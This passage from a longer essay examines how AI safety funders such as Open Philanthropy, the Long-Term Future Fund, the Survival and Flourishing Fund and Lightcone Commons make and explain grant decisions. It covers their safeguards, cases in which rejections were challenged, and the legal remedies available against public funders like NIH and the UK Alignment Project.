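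The 2020 grant was worth about $3.85 million a year, nearly eight times the first one. This is some of the best evidence in AI safety that discretion can help an unorthodox agenda, since a simple average of the advisers' opinions in 2016 might have ended the relationship. But the increase may not be entirely due to the committee, because MIRI's plans and Open Philanthropy's total giving also grew over those years. Although its research was unorthodox, MIRI was one of the oldest organisations in the field, and many people in effective altruism had known its staff for years. An unknown mathematician with the same three papers would probably never have reached a formal review.

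It is hard to say whether the larger grants were wise. In December 2020, eight months after the largest of them, MIRI reported that the research programme it had started in 2017 had largely failed. Open Philanthropy had always expected most ambitious grants to fail, so one failure is weak evidence about its judgement. But the failure does suggest that the committee had no reliable knowledge that the research was about to succeed when it increased its support.

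### Nominations and named regrantors

Some of Open Philanthropy's money now reaches researchers through FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does its own AI safety research. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* page describes a programme for academics and independent researchers, funded by a $12 million Open Philanthropy grant. The programme considers only people nominated by experts with a strong track record. FAR.AI says it relies on nominations because it lacks the capacity to evaluate proposals, and it plans to issue public calls.

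The four grants listed on the page went to researchers at Berkeley, Santa Barbara, Maryland and ETH Zurich. Three concern fairly established problems, such as testing language models for weaknesses and making their safety training harder to undo. The fourth is about explaining the decisions of AI systems that outperform people at games like chess and Go. Four grants are too few to show that nomination favours familiar topics. Experts are free to nominate someone eccentric, but a researcher whom none of them knows can't be considered.

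Manifund, the platform that also publishes the digest of funders, gives selected people, called regrantors, a budget to spend at their own discretion. It publishes their names, the amounts and usually their reasons. For example, Manifund's records show that the regrantor Joel Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a new AI safety group in Sydney, and that this was all the money the project raised on the platform.

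In his public comment, Becker praises the competence of the group's leader and says his view was "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues", one of whom he names. Reputation influenced his view, but another grantmaker who reads the comment can see that Becker and his colleague are not two independent supporters.

### Lightcone Commons

In July 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure opened a version of the S-process to any large donor. Its chief executive, Oliver Habryka, wrote in *Lightcone Commons* (2026) that he expected funders to give away $15 million to $25 million in the first round and hoped for a similar amount every three months. Evaluators rank projects in the order they would fund them. Funders can rank projects, evaluators or both, so a donor might let one evaluator direct her first $500,000 and then divide the rest between two others.

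When several funders want the same project, they share its cost in proportion to their budgets. If a donor with $10 million and another with $5 million both want a project to receive $150,000, they pay $100,000 and $50,000. If only the smaller donor wants it, she pays for all of it, and nobody can veto the grant. An unconventional project therefore needs only one donor, who either finds it herself or trusts an evaluator who likes it.

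The application form's four required sections cover what the applicant is working on, what she would do with the money, who is involved, and logistical details. The form doesn't ask for a path to impact, so a theorist doesn't have to invent one. Evaluators can still reject her for lacking one, because each of them decides what to look for. The evaluators Habryka named for the first round include Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who described how being asked for a path to impact tempted her to exaggerate. They also include Mowshowitz, Caleb Parikh of the ARM Fund, and two leaders of MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose own agenda once divided Open Philanthropy's advisers.

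Habryka strongly encourages evaluators to explain their rankings but doesn't require it. Evaluators choose who can read their explanations, and the platform encourages them to share these with all participating funders and other evaluators, an audience that doesn't include rejected applicants. This fits Porter's history of professions that justified themselves to sceptical outsiders. A donor who has never met an evaluator needs a reason to trust her, and her written arguments provide one.

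Evaluators also earn 2 percent of the money that donors direct through them, so someone who directs $2 million would earn $40,000. The fee should attract people who couldn't do the work unpaid, but it also rewards evaluators for persuading donors. An evaluator with unpopular views about alignment could lose income by ranking the projects she believes in, unless a few donors share her views. A donor who shares them can bring in her own evaluator, so the system is more open to unorthodox donors than to unorthodox applicants who don't have such a donor.

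Evaluators don't have to read every application and can ignore topics outside their expertise. Mowshowitz plans to do this, and considers it a remedy for the overload he experienced at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It should improve judgements of work within an evaluator's specialty. But an application that fits no recognised specialty might get only a brief look from the screening team, whereas every recommender in the older fund had to at least skim it.

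The first round is over, and the platform's home page, Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*, links to a report on what the round funded. A list of winners can show whether anyone backed unusual research, but not how many similar proposals the evaluators passed over or why. Further disclosure is partly voluntary. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, funders can choose whether to make their grants public, and evaluators can choose whether to publish their rankings and how much of each recommendation the funders filled.

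### Grants that nobody applied for

Lightcone Commons' evaluators can also recommend organisations that never applied. This is a form of active grantmaking, in which a funder seeks out projects to support, or decides that one should exist and finds someone to run it. Coefficient Giving increasingly does this.

Active grantmaking has advantages. A funder with a view of the whole field can notice that nobody is working on an important problem, and can approach the best person to work on it, who may be busy elsewhere and unlikely to apply. Active grantmaking can also spare a researcher from speculating about her path to impact, since the funder has already worked out why it wants the project.

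When a funder looks for someone to carry out a project, the funder's theory of impact determines what the project is. Suppose a grantmaker decides that the field needs a new group to test whether AI models hide their abilities. She asks five colleagues for names, hears of eight people, talks to three and funds one. The other seven may never learn they were candidates. A ninth person, whom none of the colleagues knew, might have argued that the tests rest on a mistaken idea of how models work. She was never refused or scored, and she missed no deadline, so she has no decision to contest.

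Active grantmaking may also leave researchers with no data about unsuccessful applicants, which Wennerås and Wold's study and Li's both relied on. A funder could partly replace such data by recording which people its staff considered, but most of the people who matter for this question were never considered.

A typical grant at Coefficient Giving needs only one sign-off besides that of the staff member who investigated it. This suits Karnofsky's preference for small groups of decision-makers, since an investigator with a strange idea has to convince only one colleague. If she convinces a senior colleague nine times out of ten, she effectively decides most of the grants she investigates, as in Aghion and Tirole's model.

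An applicant to Coefficient Giving, however, needs a yes from both people, whereas in the S-process a yes from any one of six is enough. Suppose again that one potential evaluator in ten would strongly support a heterodox project. If a single investigator looks at it and her colleague approves 90 percent of what she recommends, it has a 9 percent chance of approval, compared with 47 percent with six independent recommenders. The gap would be narrower if more than one investigator looked at the project. The lower chance isn't necessarily worse for the world, since the extra projects that a panel lets through will include bad ones.

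### Which safeguards would help a stranger

These funders use several safeguards against bad or unfair private judgement. To compare them, suppose an evaluator drops a stranger's project because a friend wrongly said that its founder is impossible to work with.

| Safeguard | Examples | Would it help the founder? |
|---|---|---|
| Several recommenders who can each fund a project | Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons | Yes, if another recommender likes the project and hasn't heard the remark or doesn't believe it |
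| Named evaluators | Manifund, most evaluators at Lightcone Commons | A little, because she knows whom to ask, though nobody has to answer |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Probably not, because the evaluator has no tie to her |
| Public grant pages | Manifund, Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI | Not directly, because they explain grants that went ahead |

Having several recommenders helps most here, and it works even if no one discovers the error, but it depends on the recommenders judging independently. Mowshowitz saw recommenders copy earlier judgements of an organisation because they had no time to form their own. The meetings that help them correct mistakes can also spread a false rumour to all six.

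The Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculators give organisations an extra chance at funding, since one speculator can make an early grant alone. In the 2025 round, the fund reported $0.59 million in early grants above what the recommenders eventually thought those organisations should get, and the organisations kept the money. The sum is small, but it shows that one speculator can sometimes secure more money for an organisation than the panel would recommend.

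Knowing evaluators' names is more useful before a decision than after it. A theorist can read what Mowshowitz or Van Nostrand has written and judge whether either is likely to understand her work, which she couldn't do with an anonymous panel. But only three of the six recommenders in 2021 agreed to make their names public, and Lightcone Commons allows pseudonyms. People have good reasons to prefer anonymity. Mowshowitz, for example, worries that directing so much money could distort what people tell him.

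Conflict-of-interest rules address favouritism towards friends more than prejudice against strangers. They don't fully prevent favouritism either, since Swedish reviewers gave higher scores to applicants with ties to a colleague who had stepped aside. The problem is especially difficult in a field where evaluators often run or support organisations that need grants themselves. *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026), for instance, combines an update on Lightcone Commons with an appeal for $650,000 for Balsa Research, a policy group Mowshowitz helps to raise money for, though readers could at least see both roles. Habryka writes that Lightcone Commons doesn't restrict which organisations evaluators can recommend, so donors seem largely responsible for spotting such interests.

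Public grant pages would reveal a pattern if an evaluator kept funding her friends, and they can show newcomers what sort of work an evaluator likes. Their value depends on what the funder writes. Critics and supporters could find plenty to argue with in the explanation of MIRI's 2016 grant, but very little in the later reference to a committee's aggregated judgement.

None of these safeguards requires anyone to tell the founder why she was turned down. The Survival and Flourishing Fund comes closest. In the discussion below *Lightcone Commons*, a commenter who helps run the fund explains that recommenders must write some kind of note on each proposal they evaluate, and that the fund asks them to give those applicants positive or negative feedback. It has added a rubric listing seven features of the most useful past notes, which an AI system uses to suggest improvements. Recommenders can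 ignore the suggestions, although one apparently told Habryka that the rubric was compulsory.

A similar checklist for feedback could ask whether it lets the applicant correct factual mistakes. If the evaluator wrote that she had heard concerns about how the founder treats colleagues, the founder could name people to ask about it who had worked with the founder. The evaluator's friend who passed on the concerns might then be more careful about repeating rumours, but might also stop passing on true warnings.

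## Cases in which grant decisions were challenged

In June 2025 Jason Green-Lowe published what five AI safety funders had told the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) when they refused to fund it. CAIP, which he had led until it closed, lobbied Congress for rules on advanced AI. Green-Lowe is an interested party, since he had lost his organisation and was arguing that the field should fund much more advocacy and less research. But he quoted two of the refusals in full, so readers can judge those themselves.

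### The Center for AI Policy

Macroscopic Ventures, the one funder in the table that has not come up before, is another donor to AI safety work.

| Funder | What CAIP heard | What CAIP could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | It fell short of an "especially high bar" for lobbying groups, and staff doubted its political skill | Its record, if it had known what record would be enough |
| Longview | It was "doing good work", but donors had more promising options in AI policy | Nothing specific |
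| Long-Term Future Fund | A standard refusal in March 2024, and one manager's worries about its message a year later | The worries about its message |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | One recommender had mainly deferred to people in Washington, and another preferred other policy groups | Very little, without knowing who those people were |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Its advisers had discussed CAIP, and it had decided against a grant | Nothing |

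The Long-Term Future Fund's manager thought CAIP was blurring the difference between unreliable AI products and AI that might kill everyone. Green-Lowe replied with three recent articles in which CAIP had plainly stated its concern about extinction. According to him, the manager did not respond to them. The fund had refused the grant a year earlier, and nobody there had a duty to reconsider.

Open Philanthropy gave the most detailed explanation. Its staff praised CAIP's policy ideas but wrote that CAIP's lobbying record, though better than they had first thought, was still not strong enough. They added that money for groups like CAIP was scarce, partly because American donors get less favourable tax treatment when they give to organisations that lobby heavily.

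Green-Lowe compared this letter with the six considerations that Open Philanthropy had published for AI governance grants. The comment on lobbying seemed to concern CAIP's track record. Staff had also called CAIP's strengths and weaknesses an "imperfect match for its activities", which might have referred to its theory of change, its cost-effectiveness or both. He found nothing on strategic judgement, awareness of risks or scale. He couldn't tell whether an "imperfect match" would have earned two or four points out of five.

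This comparison didn't show that Open Philanthropy had broken a rule, because its "holistic" approach left staff free to rely on three of the six considerations or on something else. The main reason CAIP got no grant seems to have been the high bar for lobbying groups, which isn't on the list. Green-Lowe wasn't sure that anyone had consulted the list. His comparison raised some good questions, but Open Philanthropy didn't have to answer them.

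The letter created a commitment of the kind Schauer describes. If Open Philanthropy later funded a lobbying group with a weaker record, Green-Lowe could ask why the high bar hadn't applied. To make that case, he would have to know how staff had assessed the other group, and funders rarely publish those assessments.

Green-Lowe also asked the Long-Term Future Fund manager who had worried about CAIP's message whether the fund used written standards. The manager doubted that any functional fund had "formalized grantmaking criteria". Taken literally, this is wrong, since the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the UK's Alignment Project both have them. His better argument was that the fund deliberately employed people with different principles and so had no universal criteria to publish. Green-Lowe suggested that each grantmaker could publish their own. The manager's views were already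 public, but they were spread across so many forum comments that he thought collecting them would be "kind of a pain". An applicant would have had to collect the views of every manager who might read her proposal.

Green-Lowe sent a draft to all five funders a week before publication. Several corrected factual errors, but he reported that none of the corrections affected his main point, that the funders judged most AI governance applications informally. One grantmaker warned that public complaints like his would make it harder to recruit people with political experience, which was one of the changes he wanted. Open Philanthropy had hired such a person in April 2025, before he published. Longview advertised for a policy specialist in June, but there is no good evidence that his criticism prompted this.

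CAIP's experience is only a rough guide to how funders treat technical research. Funders have extra reasons to be cautious about lobbying groups, because a clumsy one can damage other groups' relations with politicians and the tax rules are different. But Apart Research, which runs AI safety research programmes, had a similar complaint. It wrote that it had been unlucky with the depth of Open Philanthropy's reviews and had missed the chance to respond to the funder's uncertainties.

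### Detailed reasons and detailed objections

The Long-Term Future Fund had once explained its decisions at much greater length, at least for the grants it made. Its *April 2019* (2019) gives the managers' reasons for 21 grants worth $875,150. Oliver Habryka, then one of the managers, thought funders in effective altruism gave too little feedback. He tried to describe what had really persuaded him, even when another argument would have been easier to defend.

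As a result, readers can see managers backing work they doubted. Habryka recommended $30,000 for Alex Turner, a doctoral student studying how to limit an AI system's side effects. Habryka thought the research was very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems of alignment. He supported the grant because he admired how Turner had taught himself the subject and sought criticism, and because researchers he trusted were excited about the work. If Habryka had scored Turner on a rubric that gave most of its points to path to impact, the application might have failed.

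Readers can also see how much personal knowledge mattered. Another manager, Alex Zhu, recommended $30,000 each for three independent researchers with unusual theoretical agendas, one of which drew on biology and ecosystems. He wrote of each that he learned a lot about AI safety whenever they talked. He disclosed that he had co-founded a software company with one of them. Private judgement helped unorthodox research in these cases, but the researchers were people Zhu already talked to.

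When the managers posted their reasons on the Effective Altruism Forum, readers left more than 180 comments. The most controversial proposal was to spend $28,000 on copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction novel about clear thinking, for about 650 mathematics olympiad competitors. Habryka argued that the competitors were talented, young and still choosing careers, and that the book taught useful habits of thought. He admitted that he didn't know the applicant and had no strong endorsement of the team.

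Critics used these reasons against him. One pointed out that each copy cost $43, that cheaper books explained effective altruism more directly, and that olympiad medallists were the people least in need of help with logic. The same critic objected that the applicants had promised the books to organisers before they had the money. Others worried about the movement's reputation. If the fund had published only a name and an amount, none of them could have been so specific.

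However, the objections probably didn't stop any grants. The fund never paid two of the 23 grants the managers had recommended. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that legally housed the fund, had to approve each payment. It was still considering the book proposal when a private donor paid for it. The other proposal, $20,000 for work on preventing burnout, failed a legal requirement for grants to individuals. The managers recommended a revised version in the next round, but CEA declined it because it fell outside the fund's historical scope, and a private donor paid for it instead.

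Readers had also criticised the burnout proposal, but CEA's stated reason was scope, so their criticism may have had no effect. CEA's review affected one more recommendation that year. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) lists $150,000 for the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, among the grants the fund recommended but did not make. CEA's board had concerns about the grant, and a private donor again provided funding before the board decided.

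The clearest change of mind in the April discussion was Habryka's, about an applicant who hadn't received a grant. Greg, who ran a hotel in Blackpool where people could live cheaply while working on effective altruism projects, let Habryka publicly post his feedback, which raised several concerns, including that the hotel had been too eager for press coverage. Greg answered that newspapers had approached the hotel, that one journalist had arrived at the door with a photographer, and that he had since turned down about 20 requests. Habryka then added a note that this criticism was mostly false, although he still thought something had gone wrong.

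Greg had no published standard to cite, but he could correct the mistake because Habryka had told him exactly what he believed. The correction may not have changed the funding decision, since Habryka was already becoming more favorable to the project and had said he would probably support a year's funding. But it removed an error that would otherwise have stayed in Habryka's assessment of Greg.

### Why the fund stopped explaining so much

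One commenter in 2019 feared that the criticism would make grantmakers less willing to publish their reasons. He compared the critics to a parent who answers every phone call from a grown-up child by complaining that the child never calls. Another replied that grantmakers needed criticism to improve and should welcome it.

The fund later stopped requiring long write-ups, but its former chair, Asya Bergal, attributed this to workload. In 2020 the fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants. In the year to March 2023 it received 878 and made 263, with managers who typically worked three to ten hours a week. She replaced the mandatory reports with a database of grants and let some recipients stay out of it. She hoped managers would keep writing reports voluntarily, but later thought it obvious that they wouldn't without encouragement. The fund still published occasional reports.

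Bergal thought it was worth publishing fewer explanations in order to make more grants. One former manager of the fund decided not to return, partly because of scepticism about moving money mainly within existing social circles "with relatively little supervision". Publishing fewer reasons would also make it harder for outsiders to supervise the fund.

Even in 2019 the fund had published reasons only for the projects it supported. In *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, Linch (2023) explains from a manager's perspective why it seldom published reasons for rejections. Managers may know things that they can't share. A public rejection can hurt the applicant and provoke a quarrel in which the funder appears to be bullying someone weaker. It can also lead other funders to copy a highly subjective judgement. The prospect of public rejection may also deter promising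 applicants.

These are good reasons not to publish rejections, but most of them don't apply to a private email. The main obstacle to explaining rejections privately is time. If the fund had spent half an hour explaining each of the roughly 615 applications it didn't fund in the year to March 2023, it would have needed about 308 hours, which is a year's work for a manager who gives the fund six hours a week. Managers couldn't simply send applicants their internal notes, because the notes often needed a lot of editing first.

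The reasons for a rejection can also be hard to share. One manager reported that when the fund rejected a project it had seriously considered, the reason was usually the person or their fit with the project. Telling applicants "We doubt that you can do this" is unpleasant for both sides and invites an argument, but it is also the kind of judgement they most need to hear if it rests on a mistake. The same manager once wrote fairly detailed feedback for someone, but colleagues persuaded him not to send it, and he thought they were probably right.

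The Survival and Flourishing Fund has used a simpler method. One applicant recalled a message explaining that her project was not among the fund's top rejections, so she would get no detailed feedback. The fund had already ranked the applications, so this took almost no extra work. She gave up the project in that form and later thought this was the right decision. A ranking like this helps people decide whether to persist, though it doesn't tell them what to correct. It could also mislead an applicant with an unorthodox proposal, which might rank near the bottom because evaluators dislike its premises.

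### A standard that critics had to infer

Applicants for policy work had a different complaint, which was that the fund seemed to be applying a rule it hadn't published. weeatquince (2022), in *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund*, suspected that the fund almost never supported new projects that aimed to influence governments, although its website invited applications for "policy analysis, advocacy" and other work. The author, whose own policy project had received a grant in 2019, had to assemble the evidence from several places:

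- The fund's public reports contained only that one grant for influencing policy, and managers mentioned at least one more.
- The author knew of five groups that had applied, seemed competent and received nothing.
- Some applicants had heard that their projects carried serious risks that the fund couldn't specify, or that an anonymous person had vetoed them.
- Staff had told the author that they did apply a higher bar to policy work.

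Bergal, who was chair at the time, confirmed most of this. She distinguished research on policy, which the fund regularly supported, from projects that dealt directly with policymakers, for which her bar was much higher. She could recall three grants for such projects in the previous year. Her concerns included projects that promoted harmful policies, made an issue partisan, gave officials a bad impression of the field, or took a role that a better group might have filled. For borderline cases she relied heavily on advisers who worked in policy, and she sometimes withheld their comments from applicants to protect the advisers' privacy.

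The fund's published grants had made it look stricter than it was. Habryka explained that nearly all policy applicants asked the fund not to publish a write-up, so it often referred good ones to private donors. If 20 policy groups applied and four got money, but three of the four asked for privacy, an outsider would see a success rate of 5 percent instead of 20 percent. Anyone who infers a funder's standard from its published grants has this problem, especially in areas where recipients prefer privacy.

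The critic, weeatquince, also misread Habryka's questions in an interview as a sign of the fund's attitude. Habryka had spent much of the interview questioning whether policy work could succeed at all. In the comments on *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund*, Habryka replied that the post caricatured these questions and that he challenged alignment researchers in a similar way. Bergal added that this style was peculiar to Habryka, who was probably the fund manager most sceptical of policy work, and weeatquince edited the post to say so. Because the fund had several managers and no written standard, an applicant could easily mistake one manager's doubts for the fund's policy.

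They never settled whether the higher bar was sensible. Another commenter argued that most of the risks were smaller than Bergal feared, because governments already hear from so many groups that one inept newcomer would do little harm. He also thought funders tended to ignore the risk of leaving policymakers to hear only from others. Bergal answered that the projects she remembered rejecting had also seemed to offer little benefit.

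The fund kept its higher bar, but applicants could now read about it and decide whether to apply elsewhere, which could save some of them weeks of work on a hopeless proposal. The explanation was in a forum comment, though, which a newcomer might never find. Habryka pointed out that the website listed "advocacy" but not "policy advocacy", and weeatquince replied that a casual reader would assume the first included the second. Adding one sentence to the website would have prevented most of the confusion.

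### When a court can test the reasons

Courts can make public funders reconsider their decisions. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act lets federal courts set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", which includes failing to give a reasoned explanation. In 2025 researchers sued the National Institutes of Health (NIH) under this law.

In early 2025 NIH began terminating grants on subjects that the Trump administration opposed, including diversity and gender identity. It told many researchers, in similarly worded letters, that their projects no longer matched its priorities. The American Public Health Association, several researchers and other groups sued, as did 16 states. In June William Young, a federal judge in Massachusetts, ruled that the terminations before him were unlawful. He found, among other faults, that NIH had never properly defined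 the diversity research it was cutting. NIH then began restoring grants.

The researchers only had to show that the agency's reasons were inadequate, which is much easier for outsiders than proving that their projects were the best use of the money. CAIP could have made a similar argument about the grants it was refused, but no court would have heard it, because the Act covers federal agencies, not private foundations.

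The Supreme Court limited the researchers' victory in August 2025, voting 5–4 to suspend the part of Young's ruling that restored the grants, worth about $783 million. The majority thought that disputes over terminated grants probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which handles claims for money against the government. A different 5–4 majority left in place Young's ruling against the internal guidance that had led to the terminations. Only Justice Amy Coney Barrett was in both majorities. A researcher could therefore defeat the policy that ended her grant in one court and still have to sue in another to recover the money.

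These researchers also started from a stronger position than most applicants, since they already had grants. In December 2025 NIH settled related claims in the same litigation about applications it had delayed or refused under the disputed guidance. It agreed to give them its ordinary scientific review but did not promise to fund them. A rejected AI safety researcher could hardly expect more from any court, because judges will usually require a proper decision but won't choose the best research themselves.

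### What the UK Alignment Project owes its applicants

The Alignment Project's application rules do not mention appeals. However, because AISI is part of a government department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, British law gives its applicants some rights that Coefficient Giving's applicants lack.

Anyone can use the Freedom of Information Act to ask the department for records, such as the scoring guidance or the number of theoretical projects that reached the shortlist. The department normally has 20 working days to answer. It can withhold some material, including personal data and commercially sensitive information, but the requester can complain to the Information Commissioner, who can order disclosure. An applicant can also use data protection law to ask for the personal data that the institute holds about her, which may include reviewers' opinions of her abilities.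 These rights could partly make up for the institute's decision not to give most applicants individual feedback. Parliament left ARIA, another public funder, outside the Freedom of Information Act when it created the agency.

The other right is judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, rationally and fairly. English courts generally expect a public body to follow its published policy unless it has a good reason to depart from it. If one of the institute's research sponsors had sat on the final panel despite the rule against it, a rejected applicant would have had a serious argument. She would have had to act quickly, usually within three months at most, and pay for lawyers. If she won, the institute would probably have to decide again, and it could refuse her again.

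Her case would be much weaker if she complained that the panel had misjudged her theory of impact. English law has no general duty to give reasons, and courts are reluctant to second-guess academic judgement. In the early 1990s the Institute of Dental Surgery in London challenged a low research rating, which would cost it public funding, because the funding council hadn't explained the rating. The court decided that the council did not have to explain what was essentially an academic judgement. Courts have since become somewhat more willing to require reasons in other settings, but a panel's view of whether an unusual alignment agenda is promising looks very much like the kind of judgement they leave alone.

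### What the challenges changed

| Case | Was there a standard to cite? | Did the funder give reasons? | Could anyone overrule it? | What changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy | Six loose considerations at Open Philanthropy, little elsewhere | Some from Open Philanthropy, very few from most others | Nobody whom CAIP could appeal to | No funder reversed its refusal |
| April 2019 grants | No fixed criteria | Yes, at length, for the grants it recommended | CEA, which could block a payment | CEA declined one grant, and private donors paid for both of the unpaid projects |
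| Higher bar for policy work | Only a broad list on a website | Partly, and more fully once challenged | Nobody whom applicants could appeal to | Managers confirmed the higher bar and kept it |
| Terminated NIH grants | Federal law | Yes, but the judge found them inadequate | Federal courts | The guidance fell, but the order restoring the grants did not survive intact |

In the three AI safety cases, no outsider's challenge clearly won or blocked a grant. These cases probably understate how often applicants succeed, because someone who persuades a grantmaker by email to reconsider has no reason to write about it publicly, while someone who fails risks little by doing so. Greg's exchange with Habryka is public only because both agreed to publish it, and similar corrections may be fairly common in private.

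The cases also don't test the effect of precise criteria at a private funder, because none of the private funders involved had adopted any. Green-Lowe had the most to cite, but his list was loose enough to permit almost any decision. The NIH researchers succeeded with a standard that was also vague, since "arbitrary" could mean many things, but a judge decided what it meant, and NIH had to defend its reasons in front of him.

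CEA's role shows that a private fund can let someone outside its grantmaking team overrule its decisions. But CEA checked whether payments were legal and within the fund's scope, so it could only stop a grant. Rejected applicants could not ask CEA to order a second review, and a heterodox researcher is much more likely to need such a review than to need protection from a grant to someone else.
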